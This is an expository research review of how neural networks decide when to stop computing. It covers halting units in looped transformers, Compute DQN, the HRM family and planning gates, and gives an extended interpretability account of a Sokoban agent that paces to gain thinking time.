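In *Learning to Stop While Learning to Predict*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2020) first compute an ideal stopping distribution exactly from the losses on labeled examples, then train a policy to imitate it without seeing the labels. Their prior is uniform, so it does not penalize extra steps. With β = 0.1, the five losses above would give stopping probabilities of about 1%, 8%, 22%, 33% and 36%. The last step is the most likely, although it reduces the loss by only 0.01. They note that a designer who wants to save computation can choose a prior that favors early steps.

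Zhu and colleagues also pretrained Ouro with a uniform prior, so that its exits would depend on the difficulty of the input and not on a general preference for less computation. Training penalized computation only in its last stage, through the threshold used to produce the gate's labels.

The probabilistic reading establishes that these halting units approximate an optimization they cannot carry out exactly, but not how they do so. A unit that estimated the gain from the next step and subtracted a stored penalty would still perform amortized inference, because training would have fitted it to approximate the ideal stopping point without access to the label. So would a unit that recognized when the answer was ready. "Amortized" in this sense describes the task the halting unit learned, whereas an amortized rule is one mechanism for doing that task, and weighing gain against penalty at run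 time is another.

### Inside a network that adds

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed view of how a PonderNet-style network behaves. The researchers trained small looped transformers, which apply one layer repeatedly, to add two decimal numbers written with the last digit first. The networks received no information about digit positions, and each digit of the answer had its own stopping time. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits remained over 99% accurate on numbers of up to 13, 34 and 72 digits, respectively.

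Ibrahimli and colleagues then examined the activations just before each answer digit in the network trained on up to 20 digits. Probes trained separately for each loop could read a digit's position only around a particular loop, and that loop came later for later digits. Around the same loop, the network's output layer began to give the correct digit a high probability, and the activations changed the most. The network was working through the sum in order. The halting probability for each digit rose after the correct digit had become readable.

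As with parity, this pattern is evidence against a halting unit that relies only on an accurate estimate of the next step's gain. A late digit stays unreadable for many loops and then quickly becomes readable, yet the network kept running, in some cases for tens of loops.

A halting unit that predicted the loss far enough ahead would keep looping until the digit was ready, and the penalty would hardly affect it. With λp = 0.25 in this network's prior and β = 0.01, the penalty adds about 0.003 to the loss per loop. Forty loops would add about 0.12, while guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. A unit that stopped once the digit was ready would behave almost the same way without representing either the penalty or the benefit of waiting. This explanation is simpler, and it fits the timing of the halting probability well.

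Ibrahimli and colleagues did not probe for an expected gain or a penalty. They also describe their evidence as observational, since they did not edit the activations to see whether halting would change. One informative test would be to edit the activations so that a digit is readable early and see whether the halting probability also rises early.

A network trained without halting, which always ran 40 loops, learned to add numbers of the lengths used in training but did much worse on longer ones. This was a single training run, but it suggests that learning to halt helped organize the computation itself. Halting may therefore improve extrapolation as much through its effect on training as through any decisions the halting unit makes at run time.

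Other looped models stop less promptly. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) cites a finding by Olszowiec and colleagues that Ouro's gate fires several iterations after the model's preferred next token has stopped changing. The extra iterations may still reduce the loss by making the model more confident in that token.

Pagadala also trained a probe on Ouro to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change in any later loop. The probe was not shown to be better than an untrained rule that stopped once the answer probabilities changed little from one loop to the next. On Social IQa, a benchmark left out of the probe's training, the probe stopped early on most questions and lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, more than the intended limit of 1 point. Ouro's own gate stayed within that limit.

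## Networks that compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing

In ACT and PonderNet, each halting decision depends on a single number, and we would have to look inside the network to find out what that number tracks. Other systems estimate the value of each choice and take the one with the highest estimate, so they compare options at run time by design. It is less clear whether the compute penalty is a separate part of that comparison.

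### An agent that chooses how often to decide

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to play Atari video games. The agents are based on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which receives the game screen, estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary DQN runs every 5 frames, or 12 times per second. The paper's version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it before the network runs again. It can repeat an action for up to 40 frames, so it can run as rarely as 1.5 times per second.

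Each decision costs c, which the training code subtracts from the reward. If a choice lasts for τ units of 5 frames, training moves its estimated value toward

(first reward − c) + later rewards during the repeat + γ^τ × (highest value at the next decision)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less, including those during the repeat. The last term already includes the compute penalty for all later decisions, because the network learned those values in the same way.

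Orenstein and colleagues set c separately for each game, at the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN. After the same number of training decisions, Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions per second instead of 12, and scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games. It also beat a DQN fixed at 4 decisions per second on 61% of 44 games, so the lower rate alone does not explain the better scores. Compute DQN also timed its decisions sensibly. In Pong it typically decided more often as the ball approached its paddle, and in Breakout it decided less often while the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks.

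In Breakout, the decision rate halved early in training, when the agent could not yet use extra decisions, and rose again as it improved. Fojo and colleagues' ACT network never recovered from stopping after one step. The difference may arise because DQN tries random choices during training, so it keeps collecting data on the value of frequent decisions.

Orenstein and colleagues also varied the compute penalty c from a tenth of its usual value to ten times it. Agents trained with a higher penalty decided less often. High penalties lowered their scores in Breakout and Asterix but hardly changed them in Pong. However, they trained ten new agents for each value of c, and no trained agent faced a value other than its own. The experiment therefore shows how changing c affects training, but not how an already trained agent would respond to the change.

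### Why the price cannot change on its own

Suppose an agent trained with a compute penalty of 0.02 per decision can either decide eight times over the next eight units of time or decide once and repeat that action throughout. Frequent decisions would earn 1.0 point and a single decision 0.7. Ignoring discounting and everything that happens afterward, the two values are 1.0 − 0.16 = 0.84 and 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the agent decides frequently. This is a real comparison of consequences, because if the network predicted only 0.8 points from frequent decisions on a different screen, their value would fall to 0.64 and the agent would decide once.

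If the price rises to 0.06, the correct values become 0.52 and 0.64, and the agent should decide once. But the trained network still outputs 0.84 and 0.68. Subtracting the extra 0.04 from both outputs would not help, because the gap between them would stay the same. The correct adjustment subtracts 0.04 eight times from the first value and once from the second. In general, an accurate value equals

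expected game reward − c × expected number of decisions

with both expectations discounted. The network outputs only the result of this subtraction, from which we cannot recover the two parts. Even if we had both, inserting a new c would give the value of the agent's old way of playing at the new price, and the best way of playing might have changed.

The network's hidden layers might still represent the two parts separately. But training with a constant compute penalty does not encourage this, and Orenstein and colleagues did not examine the network's activations.

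Orenstein and colleagues say that their agents "reason about their compute", meaning that the agents represent the expected value of each choice, including its effect on computation. Compute DQN fits that definition. It clearly compares values that already include the penalty, but there is no evidence that it weighs the penalty separately. Orenstein and colleagues also describe the agents as seeing the cost of their computation, but that cost appears only in the training reward. They contrast their agent with an earlier system that receives the cost of planning as an input. They also hope for long-lived agents that adjust as computation becomes cheaper, but Compute DQN could do this only while it was still learning.

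### Halting heads with no charge for computation

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million weights that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It refines its answer over up to 16 rounds. After each round, a small output layer called a halting head estimates the value of halting and the value of continuing, and HRM halts if the value of halting is higher.

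In HRM, the training target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the higher of the halting and continuing values after the next round. HRM learns these values by the same general method as Compute DQN, but without a compute penalty or a discount.

With accurate values, such a network would tend not to stop early. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 after one round, 0.8 after two, and 0.9 after three and four. After each of the first two rounds, continuing is worth 0.9, which is more than halting is worth. After the third, both are worth 0.9, and HRM continues when the values are equal. It should halt only if further rounds would probably make the answer worse. With a penalty of 0.01 per round, it would stop after the third round in this example.

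HRM nevertheless averages fewer than two rounds per puzzle when training on a set of very hard Sudokus, according to *Less is More* (2025). This may be a side effect of the training targets. Once HRM solves a puzzle, the target for halting is 1, while the target for continuing is the network's own estimate for the next round, which is always slightly below 1. Halting could then score slightly higher than continuing, even though nothing penalizes another round. Early halting does save training time, because the training code replaces each halted puzzle with a new one.

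*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports that, on a larger Sudoku dataset, adaptive halting performed about as well as a fixed number of rounds while using far fewer on average. But the released code runs all 16 rounds at test time. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) changed the code to use the halting head on Sudoku tests and tried a range of thresholds. Accuracy was highest when HRM ran for the maximum number of rounds. This is unsurprising, because the head learned from correctness alone and extra rounds rarely do harm on this task.

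Several later models changed what the head learns. *Less is More* presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller and simpler relative of HRM. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) presents GRAM, which adds randomness to the refinement. *CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, 2026) places an HRM-based module inside a small language model. The table compares their training with that of HRM and Ouro's exit gate.

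| Model | What the halting head learns from | Charge for computation in training |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | whether the answer is correct now, and the best value available after the next round | none |
| TRM | whether the answer is correct now | none |
| GRAM | the same two targets as HRM | none |
| CosmicFish-HRM | the language model's overall loss | 0.01 per round |
| Ouro | whether the latest pass lowered the loss by more than 0.005 | the threshold of 0.005 |

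*Less is More* reports that removing the value of continuing from TRM changed its accuracy on hard Sudokus from 86.1% to 87.4%, which it does not consider a significant difference. But TRM runs all 16 rounds at test time without using its halting head, as *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) also notes, so this result concerns the effect of halting on learning, not the quality of the stopping decisions. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified successor whose halting head is also trained but not used in testing.

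GRAM offers a more direct comparison because it can halt at test time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* found that halting once the estimated chance of being correct passed one half worked about as well as comparing the values of halting and continuing. The released code uses this simpler rule, which is a version of the earlier threshold rule. If halting is worth 0.6 and continuing 0.95, comparing the values would make GRAM continue, while the simpler rule would make it stop with a 40% chance of being wrong. The rules' similar performance suggests that such cases are rare, or that GRAM estimates the value of continuing too poorly for the comparison to help.

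### Prices added after training

CosmicFish-HRM also compares a score for halting with a score for continuing, and allows up to 16 rounds. At run time, Lakkapragada adds 0.35 to the halting score, so the model continues only if the score for continuing exceeds the original halting score by more than 0.35. This bias works like a penalty on each further round that developers can change without retraining, which they can't do with Compute DQN. But the network does not represent the bias, because the code adds it after the network has produced both scores.

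The bias takes 0.35 from the advantage of continuing whether the model needs one more round or ten, like the constant push toward stopping in the earlier plateau example, so it is not a penalty per round either. We also can't compare it with the training penalty of 0.01, which is in units of language-modeling loss, because the scores have no known unit. As in ACT, the number of rounds has no useful gradient, and Lakkapragada does not describe a substitute, so it is unclear how much the training penalty affected the scores. The paper reports no experiments that vary the bias or remove the training penalty.

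Based on the reported step counts, halting in this model seems nearly all-or-nothing. The model averaged 2.68 rounds across the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5.95. For counts between 0 and 16 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is 5.98, which occurs only if every count is 0 or 16. The model must therefore have used either no rounds or all 16 in almost every case, with about one case in six at 16. This means the halting policy mostly determined whether the module was used at all and hardly ever stopped it partway through.

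Lakkapragada notes that the model averaged 8.4 rounds on a well-known trick question about the price of a bat and a ball, and 2.8 on a prompt about the capital of France. But a version trained to follow instructions averaged 15 rounds per token when replying to "Hello" and 5.8 when adding 1 and 2. A greeting is unlikely to benefit more than a sum from extra computation, so these counts are poor evidence that the scores track the gain from it.

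A threshold can serve the same purpose as a bias. In one of Ge and colleagues' tests, HRM subtracted the continuing score from the halting score, applied a sigmoid to the difference, and halted when the result exceeded a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the ordinary comparison, in which HRM halts if the halting score is higher. At 0.4, HRM would halt even if the continuing score were up to about 0.4 higher.

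*RecurTrace* (2026) trains a linear halting head on a looped language model, with the rest of the model frozen, to imitate an oracle that reads the same forward pass. The model must run at least two loops, which prevents the head from always stopping after one. It then stops once the head's probability of continuing falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, chosen for its accuracy on held-out data, the model averaged 2.06 loops out of a possible 16. At most 6% of its decisions can have gone beyond the minimum, so the head had little influence on the amount of computation in this setting.

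### Looking inside HRM

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes on HRM's activations. After the last round of Sudoku, the probes were about 88% accurate at identifying cells that broke a rule and about 83% accurate at telling correct cells from incorrect ones. The state therefore contains information relevant to the halting head's training target. But removing the directions that the probes used made HRM's answers no worse than removing random directions did.

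They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for a small set of important features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. HRM's computation seems to be spread across many features, so any internal estimate of the gain from another round could be hard to isolate.

These experiments measured effects on HRM's answers, not on halting, so the probes' directions could still matter for the halting head even if they matter little for the answer. Finding a direction that affects halting is easy, because each of the head's two values comes from a weighted sum of the state. Moving the state along the difference between the two sets of weights must favor one choice over the other. As with the vectors that shorten a language model's output, this would only show how to make the network stop or continue. A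 more informative experiment would change HRM's progress on the puzzle and check whether the value of continuing changes by the right amount.

HRM's mistakes provide suitable test cases. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches (a state that further rounds leave unchanged), even if the solution there is wrong. More rounds gain nothing at such a point, so a network that weighed the gain against any positive compute penalty would stop, while a head that waits for a correct answer would continue. HRM's estimated values of stopping and continuing should both be close to 0, so small estimation errors would determine which is higher.

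### When reward training makes thinking worthwhile

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) provides a theory of when training selects extra computation. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts and receives rewards, by adding an internal thought state. At each step in this "thought MDP", the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward.

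Thinking still carries a penalty, because it delays the reward and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's current policy would earn 0.5 if it acted now. If one thought would raise this to 0.6, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent should think. If a second thought would raise the value only from 0.6 to 0.65, it is worth 0.585, so the agent should act. Unlike a fixed compute penalty, this penalty is proportional to the expected reward, so with γ at 0.9 each thought has to raise the expected reward by at least a ninth to be worthwhile.

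Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in this model never thinks, because if it reached a good action after several thoughts, it could earn more by taking that action immediately. They also analyze policy iteration, a training method that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and then switches to the highest-valued action in each state. They prove that policy iteration introduces a thought action only if the resulting thought state leads the existing policy to earn more. The policy must therefore already contain better behavior that a thought can trigger.

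In the paper's example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has two thought states. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one and toward the goal in the other. After one round of training, the agent thinks first, by switching to the useful thought state, and then walks. After four rounds, it no longer thinks when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks. This is a simple case of amortization, in which the agent learns to take directly the actions it used to take only after thinking.

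The proofs assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent could benefit from thinking just to postpone a loss. They also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks. A real network may be unable to store the best action for every situation, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking could remain useful for an agent with this limitation.

They checked the condition on existing behavior by having 11 open language models add five four-digit numbers. Including the partial sums in the prompt made every model more accurate, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 96%. This shows that the right intermediate text can improve answers, though the models did not have to produce that text themselves.

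Policy iteration compares the value of thinking with the value of acting during training, then stores only the better choice, which the agent can look up at run time. The theory therefore does not imply that the trained agent compares the two values itself. Compute DQN, by contrast, repeats the comparison at every decision.

### Agents that learn planning budgets

In two studies from 2026, agents learned to decide when to run a separate planning program. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) trains a policy to choose between a fast reactive network and a planner in five navigation and movement tasks. Each action takes 1 unit of time, and planning k actions ahead adds α × k units. The policy's inputs include the reactive network's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and a short history, but not α, so α can affect the policy only through training.

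Policies trained with a higher α planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the policy learns when to plan but not how long to plan. But planning adds a penalty of α per planned action whatever the length of the plan, so the stable mix is not evidence against the policy weighing the penalty.

Removing the uncertainty score from the policy's inputs lowered the average return from −24.1 to −36.8. The effect varied widely by task. The return fell from −24.3 to −73.9 on a box-pushing task, but only from −25.1 to −27.9 on a task that involved unlocking a door. High uncertainty usually means that the reactive network will do badly and that planning would help, so the score is a useful substitute for the gain. A policy could use it by planning whenever uncertainty passed a learned threshold, without calculating the gain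 or representing α.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) froze a planner similar to AlphaZero and trained a small network, the gate, to choose how long the planner searches before each move. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake continue during the search, while the agent makes quick moves without planning. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the search uses up the player's clock. The reward contains no compute penalty, so the gate learns the downside of longer searches from their effect on the game.

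The gate outperformed every fixed search length in all five games. In Tetris it scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed length. Its choices also reflected how harmful a delay would be. In Pac-Man it reacted at once when a ghost was close and tended to search longest when the ghosts were far away. Running the gate takes far less time than searching, so deciding how long to plan adds almost no delay, and because the gate is a learned rule, it needs no further reasoning about how long to spend on that decision.

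At run time, the gate outputs a probability for each search length. It also outputs a value estimate, as the Sokoban-playing network does, but uses it only in training. Unlike Compute DQN, it therefore does not need to compare the values of different search lengths. Its choices could still result from a comparison in its hidden layers, which Muppidi and colleagues did not examine.

In Hex and Go, the gate also receives the time left on the clock, much as a prompt can give a language model a token budget. With 300 units of time, the gate strongly favored the shortest search. With 4,100 units, it chose longer searches much more often, without retraining. Labiosa and Hanna's policy could not respond to a new α in this way.

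The clock shows how much time is left, but not how useful that time would be later in the game. A gate that weighed the gain from searching now against the loss of that time later would have to estimate this. Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate with many different clock settings, so it might instead have learned which search lengths usually suit each combination of board and clock. Testing the gate on positions where more search cannot change the move would help to distinguish these explanations, especially with more time on the clock than it ever had in training. A gate that weighed the gain accurately would still choose a short search, while one that had learned to search longer whenever it had more time would not.

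## The Sokoban agent that paces before it acts

The gate in the Pac-Man and Go experiments controls a planner built by the experiments' designers. A recurrent agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban has no separate planner or halting unit, but it learned to plan within its activations. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in circles while its plan improves, even though every step adds a penalty. Researchers have traced much of its planning to individual weights, so it is a good agent to examine for an internal comparison between the benefit of more computation and the step penalty.

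### Thinking by moving

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. The network's state is a stack of grids that match the layout of the puzzle. For each move, the network runs its three layers in sequence three times, then outputs a probability for each direction. It solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

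Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time to think. To test the effect of extra time, they held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent, which has 1.29 million weights, and released it for study. It receives 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for each box it takes off. It also loses 0.1 points for every move, ten times the penalty in the original training.

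The agent does a fixed amount of computation per move. But its state carries over between moves, so it can make a harmless move and continue planning. Its halting policy is therefore part of its ordinary policy, and it stops planning when it goes to push a box.

A harmless move reduces the agent's expected return by more than 0.1. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, so each step of delay also takes 3% off the value of everything that follows. If the agent can expect 4 points from the rest of the level, a harmless move reduces its expected return by 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22.

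### Evidence that the circles buy computation

Taufeeque and colleagues define a cycle as a series of moves that returns the agent and boxes to where they were when it began. After merging overlapping cycles, they recorded 13,702 on medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps, when a mistake can still ruin the whole level.

To see what happens to the plan during a cycle, they trained a linear probe to predict which direction, if any, the agent will next push a box from each square. They scored the probe with F1, which falls when it misses pushes or predicts pushes that never happen. Because plans generally improve as a level goes on, they compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. The table gives the results on hard levels.

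| | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accuracy (F1) at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Change in accuracy per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

So the agent tends to pace when its plan is unusually poor. The faster improvement is weaker evidence that pacing helps, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the comparison did not match steps by plan quality.

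Stronger evidence comes from giving the agent extra time to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the opening position six times without carrying out its moves, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In a smaller version of the network, with one layer that runs once per move, about 60% disappeared.

In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also froze the game just as the agent was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. This removed 82% of the cycles. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after walking the cycle. In those levels, the cycle had affected the solution only by giving the network time to run.

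Some cycles have another cause. In a test level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point and went left. It seems to have switched routes partway, which creates a cycle whether or not the agent needs more time to think. Extra thinking time could remove these cycles too, by letting the network settle on a route before the agent moves.

### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

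The original agent cannot stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could also do nothing for a step, an action called a no-op. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. If the agent had been circling in order to wait, it should wait in place when the penalty for doing so is lower.

The new agents used more no-ops when no-ops were penalized less. The total number of steps in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed about the same or fell slightly. The agents still walked in circles sometimes, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to a small fraction of accidental cycles. The experiment is good evidence that training rewards stalling, and that walking in circles was mostly a way to stall.

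The result from Taufeeque and colleagues does not show that a trained agent responds to the no-op penalty, because they trained separate networks for each penalty, as Orenstein and colleagues did with Compute DQN. The agent also receives only an image of the puzzle, so raising the penalty after training would not change its activations or its moves.

The steady total is not evidence against the agent weighing the penalty either. If the no-op penalty fell, an ideal agent would wait at least as long, but it might not wait much longer. In the example with 4 points still to come, halving the no-op penalty lowers the total loss from waiting one step only from 0.22 to 0.17, because most of that loss comes from delaying the remaining points.

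Taufeeque and colleagues excluded from these counts the cycles on levels the agent had made unsolvable, where it walks in circles until time runs out. This resembles the threshold rule that never stops on an unsolvable input, but the two are not fairly comparable, because the agent cannot end the level and circling incurs the same penalty as any other walk. The versions with a no-op could provide a fairer test. On an unsolvable level, the penalty per step is 0.05 for waiting and 0.1 for walking, so an agent that weighed the two would stand still. An agent that had learned to prefer no-ops would also stand still, but one that kept walking would not be minimizing the penalty.

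### How much pacing is worth its price

Even after training, the agent sometimes pushes a box too early and makes the level unsolvable. On levels that it solved only when given six free thinking steps, it placed its first box about four steps too soon without those steps. A version of *Pacing Outside the Box* on the forum LessWrong suggests that this haste "may be bounded-rational", because solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward overall.

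A rough calculation supports this. Six free thinking steps raise the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. Suppose the agent either solves a level in 35 moves or reaches the 120-move limit with one box out of place. Measured from the start of the level, solving it adds about 4.8 to the discounted reward, so the higher success rate adds about 0.23 on average. If the agent had to walk for those six steps, the penalties alone would total about 0.56. Pacing for six steps would increase the expected return only on levels where it raised the chance of success by more than about 11 percentage points.

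The best policy for the training objective is therefore to pace on some levels and not on others, and the agent does pace selectively. But training could have produced this selectivity by strengthening a habit of pacing when the plan is poor, without the agent calculating whether pacing serves the objective.

The course of training fits this account. The benefit of free thinking time on medium-difficulty levels grew until about 200 million steps and then slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was developing better heuristics for when to think.

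### A value that does not choose the moves

The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates the total reward still to come. During training, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each move with the critic's estimate to make learning less noisy. The critic isn't used to choose moves at run time, so deleting its final layer after training wouldn't change how the agent plays.

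The policy might still use similar information, since both outputs draw on the same 256 hidden units. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore looked for value estimates deeper in the network. A linear probe on the whole grid of activations predicted the critic's output with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 97.7% to 99.7%, depending on the layer.

The probe was probably indirectly measuring the number of squares on the agent's planned route, as Taufeeque and colleagues suggest. If the agent is going to solve the level, the reward still to come depends mainly on how many moves remain, and a network that already stores its route can estimate this by counting the squares on it. Averaging the activations over the whole grid discards their positions but keeps the count, and a probe on these averages still reached 95.2% to 99.5%.

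The agent would also need more than one total to decide whether to keep thinking. It would need to compare the value of acting on its present plan with the value of improving the plan first. To choose between plans by their value, it would need a separate estimate for each. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41% to 79% of the variance in the critic's output. Taufeeque and colleagues checked by eye whether these probes were picking up the values of different plans and found no such pattern.

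They also found little relationship between the number of thinking steps a level required and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

Another probe, meant to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, reached an F1 of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not represent its own pacing. However, their probe data excluded the first five steps of each level, when most cycles begin, so the result provides little evidence about early pacing.

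A network could weigh whether to keep computing without recording that it is in a cycle. It would need an estimate of how much its plan is about to improve, and none of these probes tested for that estimate.

### Plans that steer the agent

The evidence for planning about the puzzle is much better. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with the same architecture. To call it a planner, they required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

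For the first condition, Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict where the agent would walk and push boxes. The predictions for individual squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes predicted its later moves steadily better.

The researchers tested the third condition by editing the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for moving onto the long route. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size using random vectors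 succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

These edits show that the agent uses the decoded plans, but they do not test whether it weighs the extra moves against anything, because they mark the short route as one the agent will not take.

The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists mostly of examples. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have gotten behind it to push it the rest of the way. Within a few rounds of computation, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret such revisions as the result of an evaluative search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets.

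The plans that probes can read from the agent are easier to rediscover than the process that produces them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked groups of AI research agents whether a trained Sokoban agent plans, without showing them the earlier results. On average, the groups recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They recovered the probing results best and the intervention results less well, and they missed the finding that the agent plans both forward and backward.

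### How the network builds and prunes a path

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the network uses the extra time to search or to extract more complex features from the position, as a deeper network would. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues answered much of this question by working out what individual parts of the network do.

The network's three layers have 96 channels, each a grid of activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store planned movements, and called these path channels. A high activation on a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

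To confirm that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

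They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. It worked in over 98% of cases for the channels that hold the next move. The best earlier probe achieved 82.5%.

The network builds a path in stages. Some weights detect boxes and targets in the image and activate a few path squares beside them. Others extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. The network has therefore learned part of how moves change the puzzle, although nobody gave it a model of this.

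Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and weaken it. In one large level, a path growing backward from a target went up at a fork and ran into a dead end. The negative signal returned to the fork and suppressed the upward branch, which let another branch grow until it reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations at the wall positive instead, the network's path extended through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar edits prevented this pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

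The extra steps therefore let the network extend possible routes, drop those that fail and connect the rest, as well as refine its description of the current position.

### Whether the strongest path wins on merit

When two routes for a box remain, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger direction grows while the others fade. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one took over within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

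The network holds competing paths at the same time, which the 2024 study had not found, and the strength of each path depends partly on where it leads. Targets strengthen a path and dead ends weaken it, so the network usually settles on one that works. This could count as evaluation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the mechanism "sort of a value function" in their slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

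But a path's strength does not estimate its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two half-built routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route because it had a higher activation when it reached the target. This added six moves, or 0.6 in penalties before discounting. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter route.

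The agent's usual preference for short routes therefore comes from the race to connect, not from a represented move penalty. The mechanism also has biases unrelated to how good a route is. In the example with two equal routes, it chose down over right because the weights that reinforce "down" are larger.

The winner-takes-all mechanism is best described as a rough test of whether a path works, combined with a preference for the path completed first. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this is enough to make the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches for plans using an objective of its own. Whether it is enough depends on how explicit the objective has to be. Even if we accept their argument, the objective they found is about connecting boxes to targets and doesn't include the penalty for moves.

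### What could decide when to stop pacing

None of this work identifies the mechanism that ends a cycle, but the known parts suggest a simple one. The agent-movement channels copy planned pushes from the box-movement channels, shifted to the square where the agent has to stand. Until a path for some box is strong enough, there may be no clear push to copy, and the agent moves about without committing to one. Once a path is strong enough, the agent goes to push that box.

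Under such a rule, the agent would pace while its plan is poor and stop when the plan is ready. The rule would also explain why thinking time without a penalty replaces pacing. The penalty could have influenced how strong a path must be before the agent acts on it, but the agent would not need to represent the penalty or predict how much its plan will improve.

The rule is only a hypothesis, and the reverse-engineering is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The unexplained parts could contain an estimate of the gain from further planning.

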